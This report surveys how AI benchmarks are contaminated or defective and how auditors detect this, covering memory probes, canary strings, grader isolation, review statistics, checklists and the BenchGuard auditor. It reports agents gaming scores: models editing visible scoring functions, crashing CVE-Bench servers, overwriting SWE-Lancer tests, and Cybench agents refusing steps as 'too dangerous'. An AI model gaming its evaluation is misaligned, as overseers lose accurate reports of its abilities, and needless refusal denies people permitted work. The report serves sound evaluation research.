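In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues measured how much such filters miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which are examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words or supply the idea needed to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of the CodeForces programming-contest problems. The best standard filter removed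 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. One of the training sets also contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test made of logic puzzles. Olmo's makers have since fixed this.

A leaked task does not always raise the score, so its effect has to be measured separately. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on data in which 4 examples in 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. Scores on other, unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. The team estimates that real training data is contaminated at this rate, but it found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data, so the experiment does not show that such contamination raised Olmo's scores.

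Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, designed 2,048 tasks that nobody could solve without a leak. Each task has four options, and the right one depends on a private fact that the task does not contain. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half of the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the other half, so for each task one copy had seen the fact and the other had not. On tasks whose facts they had not seen, the copies scored about 25%, the rate of guessing. Seeing the fact raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks. Because the effect varies so much, an auditor cannot correct a contaminated score by subtracting a standard amount.

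### Marker strings

Benchmark makers can add a canary string, a unique run of characters, to their files so that developers can drop every document containing it from their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, pioneered the practice in 2022. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings so that existing filters would catch their files too.

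It is unclear how well canary strings have worked. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce them. Google searches for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering on the strings, and this can also catch copies that have lost their string. Anthropic filters on canary strings, and nobody outside the company knows how one got into Opus 4.5.

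A model that can recite the string must have trained on something that contained it, but that could have been a blog post about evaluations. Reciting the string is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the model saw the tasks. Anthropic suggests that people who publish model answers to benchmark questions add markers to those answers too, because they also end up in training data.

### Tasks from before and after the training date

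Outsiders rarely have access to a model's training data, but they can often compare the date it ends with the dates tasks were published. If a model does much better on tasks published before that date than on later ones, the earlier tasks may have been in its training data. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after the end of Claude Mythos Preview's training data, so leaked solutions are an unlikely explanation for its 97.6% score. Anthropic could not offer the same assurance for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 49 mathematics problems drawn from papers posted in June 2026, because the model's training data may run into that month.

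*BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, notes that recent cybersecurity benchmarks reported only limited differences in scores between older and newer tasks. Lower scores on newer tasks may also have causes other than leaked answers. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 tasks created after its release, and the newer tasks may be harder.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) got around this problem by disguising both sets of tasks and measuring how much each score changed. Their software rewords the issue, renames files, classes and functions, reorders the code within files and rewrites the lines near the bug, without changing how the program behaves. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming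 lowered scores the most, while rewording the issue made little or no difference. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 11.2 points on the old tasks but did not fall on the 110 new ones, which suggests that familiarity with the old tasks had been raising its score.

The comparison is based on few successes. GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the new tasks, so a loss in the same proportion would have meant solving four or five fewer. Familiarity with a project can also help without any memory of the solution, just as an engineer who knows Django well finds bugs in it faster. It is also harder to guess what the code does from a name like `LedgerSuite` than from `QuerySet`.

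### Freshly written parallel tests

Auditors can also write new questions that match the old ones and see whether scores fall. A well-known early example is GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the two sets as matched on human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of the answers. Accuracy fell by up to 8 points on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger falls, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation between models (r² = 0.36).

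A lower score on the new questions can also mean that they are harder in some way that the makers did not match. *Excess Separability* proposes testing whether a classifier can use superficial features alone to tell the old and new questions apart. If it is right only about half the time, the matching worked.

Small differences also need statistical tests. *GSM-Symbolic* reported that all 25 models it tested did worse on template-generated variants of GSM8K problems. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reanalysed 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight.

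A similar test from 2026 had the opposite result to GSM1k. Anthropic found that the training data of Claude Mythos Preview contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. It rewrote 100 items by hand, for example to ask for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals, so Anthropic concluded that memory had contributed little. That is probably right, but the higher scores suggest that the new versions were slightly easier, which could hide a small benefit from memory. Anthropic also found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, another test with images, in its training data. It could not write enough equivalent questions for that test, so it left the result out of its report.

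### OpenAI's memory probe

In a memory probe, testers ask a model for details of a task that it could know only from training. OpenAI published one in February 2026, as part of the audit that also found defective tests in SWE-bench Verified. The probe covered GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, each from a different company.

OpenAI automated the questioning with another model, GPT-5. For each benchmark task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference solution and hidden tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details that the target model had not been told. It could change its question, the target's general instructions or the opening words of the target's reply, and adjust its approach based on earlier answers.

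After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had the solution, so its questions might have revealed it. A second judge checked the "strong" cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

| Target model | What GPT-5 told it | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Task ID and part of a sentence from the issue | The file, the function and the two lines of code that the fix added |
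| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task ID and the subject of the issue | The file, the method, a code comment and the lines that the fix removed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Task ID | Details of the issue and the whole code change, with line numbers |

The Gemini example is the hardest to explain unless the model had seen the solution. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact reference solution, but the model put the two lines earlier in the function than the developers had. In that position, the lines would reject users whose login name arrives under another label, such as an email address. Opus 4.5 reproduced code that the fix deleted, so it could have learned that code from an old copy of the project without seeing the fix.

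OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model had memorized. A similar probe of SWE-bench Verified by Chen and colleagues gives a rough figure. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece and judged the models' answers. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of leakage, and on more than 18% the model reproduced details of the solution or the tests. The 65% figure includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which might be a guess based on familiarity with the project.

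OpenAI's probe found weaker signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro. Cases were rarer and less serious, and no model produced a complete word-for-word solution.

Auditors can also check models' submitted work for signs of memorised solutions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each patch with the reference solution and estimate the probability that the model had memorised it. Identical code counted as evidence only if a competent programmer could easily have written something else. Anthropic's chosen threshold excluded 8% to 15% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version. Without those problems, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, while its full lead on SWE-bench Pro was 24 points. Memorisation therefore seems to explain little of the improvement, although this check misses a model that remembers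 the idea of a fix and writes new code for it. Raghavendra and colleagues found little overlap between models' code and the reference solutions in their own coding benchmark, but they do not treat this as proof that the models had never seen the solutions.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes comparing a model's answers across separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised solution will stay the same. Identical answers are weaker evidence of memorisation when the fix is short, because a model may write the same two lines every time if the bug has only one natural fix.

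### How memory helps with an underspecified test

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. An engineer who read only the issue and the code would have no reason to choose that name.

While working on the task, GPT-5.2 noted that Django might have added an `edit_only` parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2. Version 4.1 did add it, and the model had apparently learned this from the release notes. The task's code predated that version, so the model was using information from a later release to meet a requirement that the task had left out.

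Defective tests and contamination make each other worse. Suppose that two models are equally good at fixing bugs, and that the tests for 80 of 500 tasks require details that the instructions leave out. If one model has memorised the details for half of those tasks and the other has memorised none, the first will score eight percentage points higher. If an auditor adds these details to the instructions, both models can pass and the advantage disappears. A model that has memorised a wrong answer key gains an advantage in the same way.

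### Answers within reach during the test

A model that has never seen a solution may still find it while working on the task. The answer may be in the environment, as when saved history gave Claude an unfair advantage in Anthropic's internal tests. It may also be in the task itself, as when a bug report gives away the fix. According to *Cross-Context Verification*, Aleithan and colleagues found that 32.67% of successful SWE-bench patches involved such leaks.

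Web search makes such leaks more likely, because people discuss benchmark questions online. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with web access, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam. The model could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as search results or links on pages it had read. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed all the transcripts for signs that Fable had retrieved an answer from a source about the exam, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as incorrect. This scoring may slightly understate the model's skill, since it might have solved some of those questions anyway, but it removes any benefit from looking up the answer.

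### Baselines that should score near zero

Auditors can find clues and grader flaws by testing systems that cannot have the skill. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and random guessing on questions with four options should score 25%. In a partial-input baseline, auditors hide something essential, such as the question, the picture or the code, and check whether a model can still answer. If any of these systems scores clearly higher than it should, points on the test can be earned without the skill.

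An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, and a classifier did well on SNLI without reading the premise. Both earned these scores without the skill being tested. In Singh's results, models without the private fact scored almost exactly at the guessing rate, as they should on a sound test.

It is better to repair the grader than to correct scores for such a baseline. For example, when a change is not allowed, the grader could require the agent to tell the customer so. A correction would assume that every agent passes the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes. If those tasks were a share g of the total, an agent with an overall score of s would have solved a share (s − g) / (1 − g) of the rest. With g = 38%, a score of 60% would become 35%. The assumption is wrong for τ-bench because an agent that tries to help a customer may make a change it should have refused, and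 so fail a task that the do-nothing agent passes.

A high partial-input score can also come from memory, and testing models on new or unfamiliar material helps to show when it does. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a study in which Liang and colleagues gave models the issue text from SWE-bench Verified without the project's files. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for projects outside the benchmark. The 53% suggests that issue texts often give the location away or that models know many public projects well. The 23-point gap is better evidence that they remember the benchmark's projects in particular.

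### Keeping the grader out of reach

Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, got near-perfect scores on most of eight agent benchmarks in April 2026 without solving the tasks. The researchers blame a general failure to isolate the grader from the agent.

The grader, hidden tests and reference answers should be in an environment that the agent can neither read nor change. When the agent has finished, the evaluator should copy over only the work the task asked for and treat it as untrusted. The evaluator can then rerun the do-nothing agent to confirm that it scores zero.

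Keeping the scoring function separate from the model matters in ordinary testing too, because some models game their scores without anyone asking them to. Buntz cites a 2025 finding by METR that older models did this in up to 100% of runs on certain tasks where they could see the scoring function. A scoring function can still be inaccurate even when it is hidden from the model.

### Private tests and outside review

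A benchmark maker can prevent many leaks by keeping the tasks secret. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-2, a small and very old model, got strong leaderboard scores after being trained on public test sets. OpenAI now favours privately written benchmarks and gives the example of GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. This costs much more than collecting tasks from the web.

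Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Researchers found the wrong answer keys in MMLU and the unfair tests in SWE-bench Pro by reading the tasks, but they can't read the internal benchmarks that Anthropic cites as further evidence that memorization does not explain Mythos Preview's gains. Anthropic also had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a physics benchmark, and reports scores on its own internal version. The corrections may well be good, but readers can't check them.

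Keeping only some of the tasks private, as Bean and colleagues recommend, is a compromise that lets outsiders audit the public tasks. A model that does much worse on the private ones has probably benefited from leaks. The comparison works only if the maker divides the tasks at random and keeps enough of them private. With 250 tasks in each part and scores around 75%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so a difference of less than 8 points could easily be due to chance. Most of the effects Singh measured were smaller than 8 points.

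Private tasks lose some of their value with use, even if nobody leaks them. Bean and colleagues point out that when developers keep adjusting their methods to improve a benchmark score, the methods become tailored to that benchmark. The benchmark's maker can slow this by limiting how often developers may run the private tasks. It can also give independent auditors confidential access so that someone outside the company has read the tasks.

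## How human reviewers carry out an audit

Access to a benchmark's tasks helps outside auditors only if they read the tasks in a way that exposes defects. Reviewers who read the instructions alongside the reference answer tend to find both reasonable. Organisations that review school examinations have dealt with this problem for longer. The Center for Assessment (2021), for example, uses panels of qualified experts to examine both the questions and the documents that describe the test. Audits of AI benchmarks use a similar process.

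### Stating the claim and drawing a sample

Reviewers first write down the claim the score has to support, because a fault can invalidate one claim and barely affect another. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers describe measuring whether agents can predict which tasks they will get right. On τ-bench, the customer service test, an agent that was confident and correct looked overconfident if the reference answer was wrong. When the researchers kept only tasks without known grading errors, almost every agent did better on this measure.

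In a hypothetical example, an agent solves 95% of the tasks and reports 95% confidence in each. If 6% of the reference answers are wrong, it scores about 89%. The error in its measured accuracy is modest, but the agent appears overconfident by about six points even though its confidence matched its true accuracy.

The reviewers then choose which tasks to read. Tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder version of the command-line benchmark, received an average of three hours of human review each, according to the blogger jonathanpgabor in *Every Benchmark is Broken*. At that rate, one person would need 1,500 hours to review 500 tasks and 180 hours to review 60.

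A random sample of 60 can still put a ceiling on the share of defective tasks. If the true share is p, the chance that n randomly chosen tasks are all sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are defective, a random sample of 60 has about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of containing no defective tasks. Reviewers who find no defects in 60 tasks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true defect rate is below about 5%. When reviewers find no defects in n tasks, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 tasks without a defect. If they find six defects in 60 tasks, the best estimate of the defect rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 20%.

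The ceiling assumes that the reviewers recognise every defect they see. If they recognise only three-quarters of them, the ceiling rises from 4.9% to 6.5%. The ceiling also applies to the benchmark as a whole, not to each part. Only 20 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified involve restructuring code, so a random sample of 60 would contain two or three of them on average. A claim about restructuring tasks needs a separate sample.

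Random sampling is a slow way to find rare defects, so auditors often add a second sample of suspicious cases. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest ways to pick these cases from the records of agents' attempts. A success that took very few steps may point to a shortcut, and a failure near a step limit may point to faulty tools. The team, which includes researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used this approach on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, after scores were unexpectedly low. In several of the low-scoring attempts, the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, so the score partly reflected refusals and early stops, not just skill.

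Reviewers should calculate the defect rate from the random sample alone. Including suspicious cases, such as problems that OpenAI's o3 model kept failing, would overstate the rate.

### Attempting the task before reading the answer

For each task in the sample, the reviewer attempts the task using only the instructions, in the same environment as the agent, and writes down every assumption. The reviewer opens the reference answer and the tests only after finishing, then runs the new solution through the grader. If it fails, either the reviewer made a mistake or the task requires something the instructions leave out. A reviewer who reads the answer first loses this evidence, because a required detail such as the function name `get_annotation` looks natural to someone who has already seen it.

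Task writers cannot easily check their own work. They know what they meant, so they fill gaps in the instructions without noticing. Expertise can make this worse, because experts take more for granted. Task writers also tend to design tests with their own solution in mind, so they may overlook the same case in both.

jonathanpgabor gives examples of defects that expert authors missed. One Terminal-Bench 2.0 task involves recognising internet addresses, which consist of four numbers separated by dots. The makers' own solution breaks the task's instructions by accepting two-digit numbers that start with a zero, such as "01", and none of the tests includes a leading zero. In another task, the agent has to recover lost changes to a website from the project's saved history. Copies of the updated files were also in a folder that the agent could read, so it could pass by copying them. The makers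 had missed this even though they had told an AI agent to try to cheat on every task.

Medallists from international programming contests built LiveCodeBench Pro. Their paper praises the rigorous tests of Codeforces, the contest site where many of the problems come from. But the tests they published are different and accept some wrong solutions. The official leaderboard may use the Codeforces tests, but developers who check their own models probably use the public ones.

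These cases show that expertise and hours of review are not enough to catch every defect, though they do not prove why the authors missed them. A reviewer who did not write the task at least starts without the author's assumptions.

### Independent judgement and unseen defects

At least two people should judge each task separately before they discuss it. In a similar procedure for school assessments, EdReports (2023) has reviewers gather evidence and assign ratings alone before a weekly one-hour team meeting. Working separately prevents a confident reviewer from swaying the others, and it lets auditors estimate how many defects everyone missed.

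Suppose that reviewers A and B read the same tasks. A finds 30 defects and B finds 24, of which 18 are the same, so together they have found 36. B found 18 of A's 30 defects, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the defects, B's 24 are 60% of the total, which must be 40. In general, if A finds n₁ defects, B finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Here that gives an estimated total of 30 × 24 / 18 = 40 defects, so about four remain unseen. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, the estimate has a standard error of nearly three defects, so the number unseen could plausibly be anything from zero to about nine.

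The formula assumes that all reported defects are real, that the reviewers work independently, and that no defect is harder to find than another. The last assumption is usually false. Suppose the benchmark also contains 20 physics errors that both reviewers miss because neither knows physics. They still find 30 and 24 defects with 18 in common, and the formula still gives 40. But the true total is 60, so the reviewers have missed 24 defects instead of four.

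The estimate can also be far too low just because the reviewers find some defects harder to spot than others. If each reviewer finds 90% of 30 obvious defects and 20% of 30 subtle ones, they will find about 33 each, with 25 or 26 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 43 defects, although there are 60.

Discussing the tasks too early also lowers the estimate. If discussion had raised the overlap in the first example from 18 to 23, the reviewers would have found 31 defects between them and the formula would give a total of about 31, making the audit look complete.

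Other problems push the estimate up. If reviewer A concentrates on the tests and reviewer B on the instructions, few of their findings will overlap. False alarms also raise the estimate, since usually only one reviewer reports them. When reviewers have similar training and look for the same things, though, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. A third reviewer from another field is then more useful than one with the same background.

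### Recording, settling and reporting

The record of each defect should contain enough detail for someone outside the audit to check it. It should include the task version, the exact wording of the instructions, the part of the test or reference answer that conflicts with them and, if possible, a solution that is scored incorrectly. It should also give the defect's severity, which depends on how many solutions are scored incorrectly and whether their scores are too high or too low. The leading-zero fault in Terminal-Bench is fairly minor because it benefits only agents that make one particular mistake. The exposed website files are more serious because an agent that notices them can avoid using the tested skill altogether.

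Reviewers can often settle a disagreement by running the disputed solution or looking up the fact. If two specialists still read the instructions differently after attempting the task, their disagreement is evidence that the task is ambiguous. Reviewers should keep a record of their original verdicts after reaching a consensus, because the agreement statistics and the estimate of unseen defects depend on them.

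The final report should state how many tasks the reviewers read and how they chose them. It should also list what nobody checked, such as the software environment or questions outside the reviewers' fields. Without that list, a reader may assume the physics is sound because the report mentions no physics errors, even if nobody checked the physics.

### BetterBench

Checklists help reviewers examine different benchmarks in the same way. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early checklist of 46 criteria, based on published work and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. The paper applied it to 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems.

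Three of the researchers first scored the same benchmark and clarified any criteria they had interpreted differently. At least two then reviewed each benchmark independently and agreed on a final score. A third was available to settle disagreements but was never needed. For each criterion, a benchmark received 15 points for meeting it, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for only mentioning it and 0 for ignoring it. The team considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

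| Stage | Examples of criteria | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Definition of the skill, involvement of experts in the field, scores for humans and for random guessing | 10.8 |
| Implementation | Working code, a script that reproduces the published results, protection against contamination | 6.2 |
| Documentation | Account of how the makers built the benchmark, its limitations, statistical significance of results | 10.1 |
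| Maintenance | Regular checks of the code, a way for users to report problems, a named contact | 9.6 |

Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy script for reproducing the original results, and four more had scripts for only some of the results. Fourteen reported no repeated runs and no measure of uncertainty. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Developers still commonly reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

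These scores mostly describe how well the makers designed, documented and maintained their benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues did not try to judge whether each benchmark measures the intended skill, which they thought would require experts in each field. A benchmark could do well on their list and still have many errors in its answer key. All the criteria have equal weight, so a maker can raise the average by adding a contact address. The team accepts this because they think even easy improvements make a benchmark better.

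### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The checklist by Zhu and colleagues deals more directly with whether the scores are right. It separates task validity (whether success requires the skill) from outcome validity (whether the grader detects success), and adds a third part on reporting. Reviewers score each item 1 if the benchmark satisfies it and 0 if not, and skip items that do not apply.

| Part | Items | What reviewers check |
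|---|---|---|
| Task validity | 10 | Stated versions of tools, reliable outside services, no data left over from earlier runs, answers out of the agent's reach, a fixed environment, correct reference answers, an automatic solution that proves the task is possible, explanations for odd results in trial runs |
| Outcome validity | 20 | For text answers, acceptance of equivalent wordings and no credit for guessing or listing every option; for LLM judges, evidence of accuracy; for code, verified tests that cover unusual cases; for changes to a system, recognition of every acceptable end state |
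| Reporting | 13 | Open data and code, protection against contamination, a clear statement of the skill, known flaws and their effect on scores, statistical significance, comparisons with humans and with trivial agents |

The team began with 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025. It examined ten in detail: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. It found no acknowledgement of design or implementation weaknesses for eight of the ten, and none met every reporting item.

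The team also ran experiments to measure how much some of the faults mattered:

- KernelBench overstated how often agents' graphics-chip code was correct by about 31 percentage points. Its tests varied the numbers in the input data but not the data's shape or layout in memory.
- WebArena overstated performance by 1.4 to 5.2 points, in part because its LLM judge accepted empty replies on some tasks.
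- OSWorld, a test of using a computer, understated one agent's performance on its web browser tasks by 28 points. Real websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks. Thirteen tasks are 28% of the total, so the figure implies that the agent would have solved every one of them.
- SWE-Lancer, a test of paid software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. By replacing them with a test that always passes, it could score 100% without doing any of the work.

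SWE-Lancer met eight of the ten items on task validity and its average looks respectable, but an agent could pass the entire benchmark by overwriting the tests in one archive. A reader should therefore check which items a benchmark fails and how much each failure changes the scores. The average is useful mainly for comparing practices across the field.

The checklist is more useful to builders when they act on it before release. In CVE-Bench, where agents attack deliberately vulnerable websites, one type of attack involves making the database pause and inferring its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command but did not check that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. The team found another fault because one other type of attack succeeded in every trial run. The agents had a shortcut to the target server, and closing it cut success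 rates by 10 points.

Some builders now publish assessments of their own benchmarks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve machine-learning methods for science, explains how it meets each part of the checklist and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. Readers can check these specific claims, but the assessment is not independent.

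### Official guidance

Government bodies have published mostly voluntary advice on several of these steps. NIST's draft guidance of January 2026 covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results. A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments.

CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models, has also searched its own records for cheating. (NIST has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Hamin and Edelman reported in late 2025 that in at least 4.8% of attempts on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents had succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. On Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, each kind of cheating accounted for 0.1% to 0.3% of attempts.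 Hamin and Edelman recommend reading transcripts, closing loopholes and stating in the instructions what agents may not do. They also want evaluators to agree on rules for each benchmark, since otherwise one may count a web search as cheating and another may allow it.

The British government's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires builders to prove that a person or a leading model can complete at least one task, and to provide a further example for each distinct category. They must also run a leading model and check the records by hand for tool failures and similar faults. This is a sensible minimum, but completing one task in a category doesn't rule out faults in all the others.

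The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more detailed advice on running existing tests. It recommends doing small trial runs before the full run and reading the transcripts of failed or odd attempts. It also advises evaluators who adjust their instructions to get the best from a model to do so on different tasks from those used for the final score. The guide does not say how many test items evaluators should inspect by hand or which steps to prioritize on a small budget.

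### Reviewing the data at conferences and correcting it afterwards

Many benchmarks first appear in conference papers, so conference reviewers could catch some defects before other researchers start to rely on the benchmarks. jonathanpgabor proposes that conferences require sample data with every benchmark paper and encourage reviewers to audit it. The blogger thinks this would be more useful than reviewers' current judgements of originality and method. Makers of private benchmarks would object to handing over tasks, but they could publish some and keep the rest secret.

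The main difficulty is the time reviewers need. At three hours per task, a reviewer with nine hours could check three tasks. If 10% of the tasks are defective, that reviewer has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of finding at least one defective task. Three reviewers who each checked different tasks would have a 61% chance. If half the tasks were defective, a single reviewer would have an 88% chance. A brief check would therefore usually catch benchmarks with many defective tasks but miss many of those with fewer. It would work better for short questions, which take minutes to read, than for long agent tasks.

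jonathanpgabor also wants benchmark makers to accept corrections as open-source software projects do. Anyone could report a fault or submit a repair, and the makers would release a Terminal-Bench 2.1 that fixed the known faults and changed nothing else. Evaluators would need to rerun models only on the repaired tasks.

A benchmark maintainer who commented on the post thought this underestimated the work. Rerunning agents takes a long time, and companies often withdraw older models, so nobody can test those again. Frequent changes also make it harder to compare results over time, which is the purpose of a fixed set of tasks. Maintenance also brings little recognition. Eriksson and colleagues cite research finding that dataset work has low status among machine-learning researchers, who value building models more.

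Clear version numbers would solve part of the problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a numbering scheme that distinguishes bug fixes from design changes, so that evaluators can trace every result to an exact version. If a correction changes 15 of 100 tasks, evaluators can still compare a withdrawn model with newer ones on the other 85, provided someone kept its result for each task.

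## AI systems that audit evaluations

An AI auditor can read every task in a benchmark for less than a dollar per task, while people need three hours per task and so can read only a sample of most agent benchmarks. Unlike the statistical search for wrong answer keys, an AI auditor doesn't need results from dozens of models, so builders can use it before they release a benchmark. Its main weakness is that many of its reports are wrong or trivial, and people have to sort them.

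### Defects between the parts of a task

An agent task has four parts that have to be consistent with each other: the instructions, the environment, the reference solution and the scoring code. In many defective tasks, each part makes sense on its own, and a reviewer can find the fault only by comparing two of them.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from fields such as computational biology and geoscience. The task's instructions ask for an ordered list of drugs with one SMILES string per line. SMILES notation represents a molecule's structure as text, so the antiviral drug foscarnet is written `OC(=O)P(=O)(O)O`. However, the scoring code looks for the word "Foscarnet". An agent will therefore fail, however good its list is, unless it ignores the instructions and writes drug names.

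The mismatch is hard to spot from the instructions or the code alone, because the instructions look like an ordinary chemistry request and the code looks like a sensible check on a list of drug names. The benchmark's makers can fix the task by changing either part. In another task, the instructions name the data file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads a different file, recorded at 100 Hz. Annotators and subject specialists had reviewed both tasks over several rounds. Tu and colleagues blame "solution fixation", task writers' tendency to treat their own choices as self-evident.

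The mismatch can also be between the environment and the scoring code. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes an example in MedAgentBench, where agents work with medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the environment returns a message saying the change succeeded, although no code carries it out. The scoring code then uses that message as its evidence. The benchmark's makers documented that the environment makes no changes, but the agent isn't told this.

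### How BenchGuard compares the parts

BenchGuard, which Tu and colleagues released in April 2026, puts all four parts of a task into one prompt and asks a language model to work through six steps:

1. Read the instructions and identify the output they ask for.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line and check its data, method and output format.
3. Trace the scoring code and check that it tests what the instructions ask for and accepts every valid form of answer.
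4. Look for missing, contradictory or impossible requirements in the instructions.
5. Look for problems in the environment, such as missing software or wrong file paths.
6. Merge duplicate findings, separate any that combine two faults, and write the report.

Some rules are meant to limit false alarms. In step 4, a missing choice of method or threshold counts, but a missing detail that the agent could find by opening the files, such as a column name, does not. In step 6, the model reports two findings as one if a single repair would fix both.

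BenchGuard sorts defects into four categories with 14 subcategories:

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong method, wrong data, wrong output format |
| Scoring | Bias towards one solution, check that differs from the instructions, valid answers not covered, wrong tolerance, no allowance for randomness |
| Instructions | Missing requirement, contradiction, impossible task |
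| Environment | Missing software, wrong path, insufficient resources |

BenchGuard assigns a fault to the instructions when it could belong to either the instructions or the reference solution, so its counts by category partly reflect this rule.

Each finding cites lines of code or text and suggests a repair. The model also rates how serious the fault is and estimates the probability that it is real. BenchGuard drops findings with a probability below 0.3. Tu and colleagues warn that these estimates are not calibrated, so findings with a probability of 0.9 may be wrong much more than 10% of the time.

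### How much BenchGuard finds

The BenchGuard team's audit of ScienceAgentBench found 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's makers confirmed. The team then tested how many each of five models found on its own. For BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, the team compared BenchGuard's findings with revisions made by human experts. The experts had revised 17 of the 50 tasks in a subset called Verified-50, and the team divided their changes into 24 separate issues. Gemini 3.0 Flash judged whether each finding described the same problem as an expert's revision.

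| Auditor model | Confirmed defects found (of 12) | Expert issues matched exactly (of 24) | Findings that match exactly | Findings that match at least partly | Cost for 50 BIXBench tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 11 | 33.3% | 83.3% | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 9 | 47.1% | 76.5% | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 12 | 23.3% | 55.8% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 13 | 38.7% | 67.7% | $5.98 |
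| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 8 | 23.3% | 60.0% | $3.64 |
| All five together | 11 | 20 | | | $14.38 |

Together, the five models exactly matched 20 of the 24 expert issues, the paper's headline figure of 83.3%. The best single model matched 13 (54.2%), and only 11 issues were found by at least three models. The combined total dropped to 19 when GPT-5.4 decided what counted as an exact match, and to 17 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

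The ScienceAgentBench figures are weaker evidence because BenchGuard originally found those 12 defects, so the list would not include any defect it cannot detect. The BIXBench experts worked separately from BenchGuard, though four of the six researchers have ties to Phylo, the company that published the experts' revisions.

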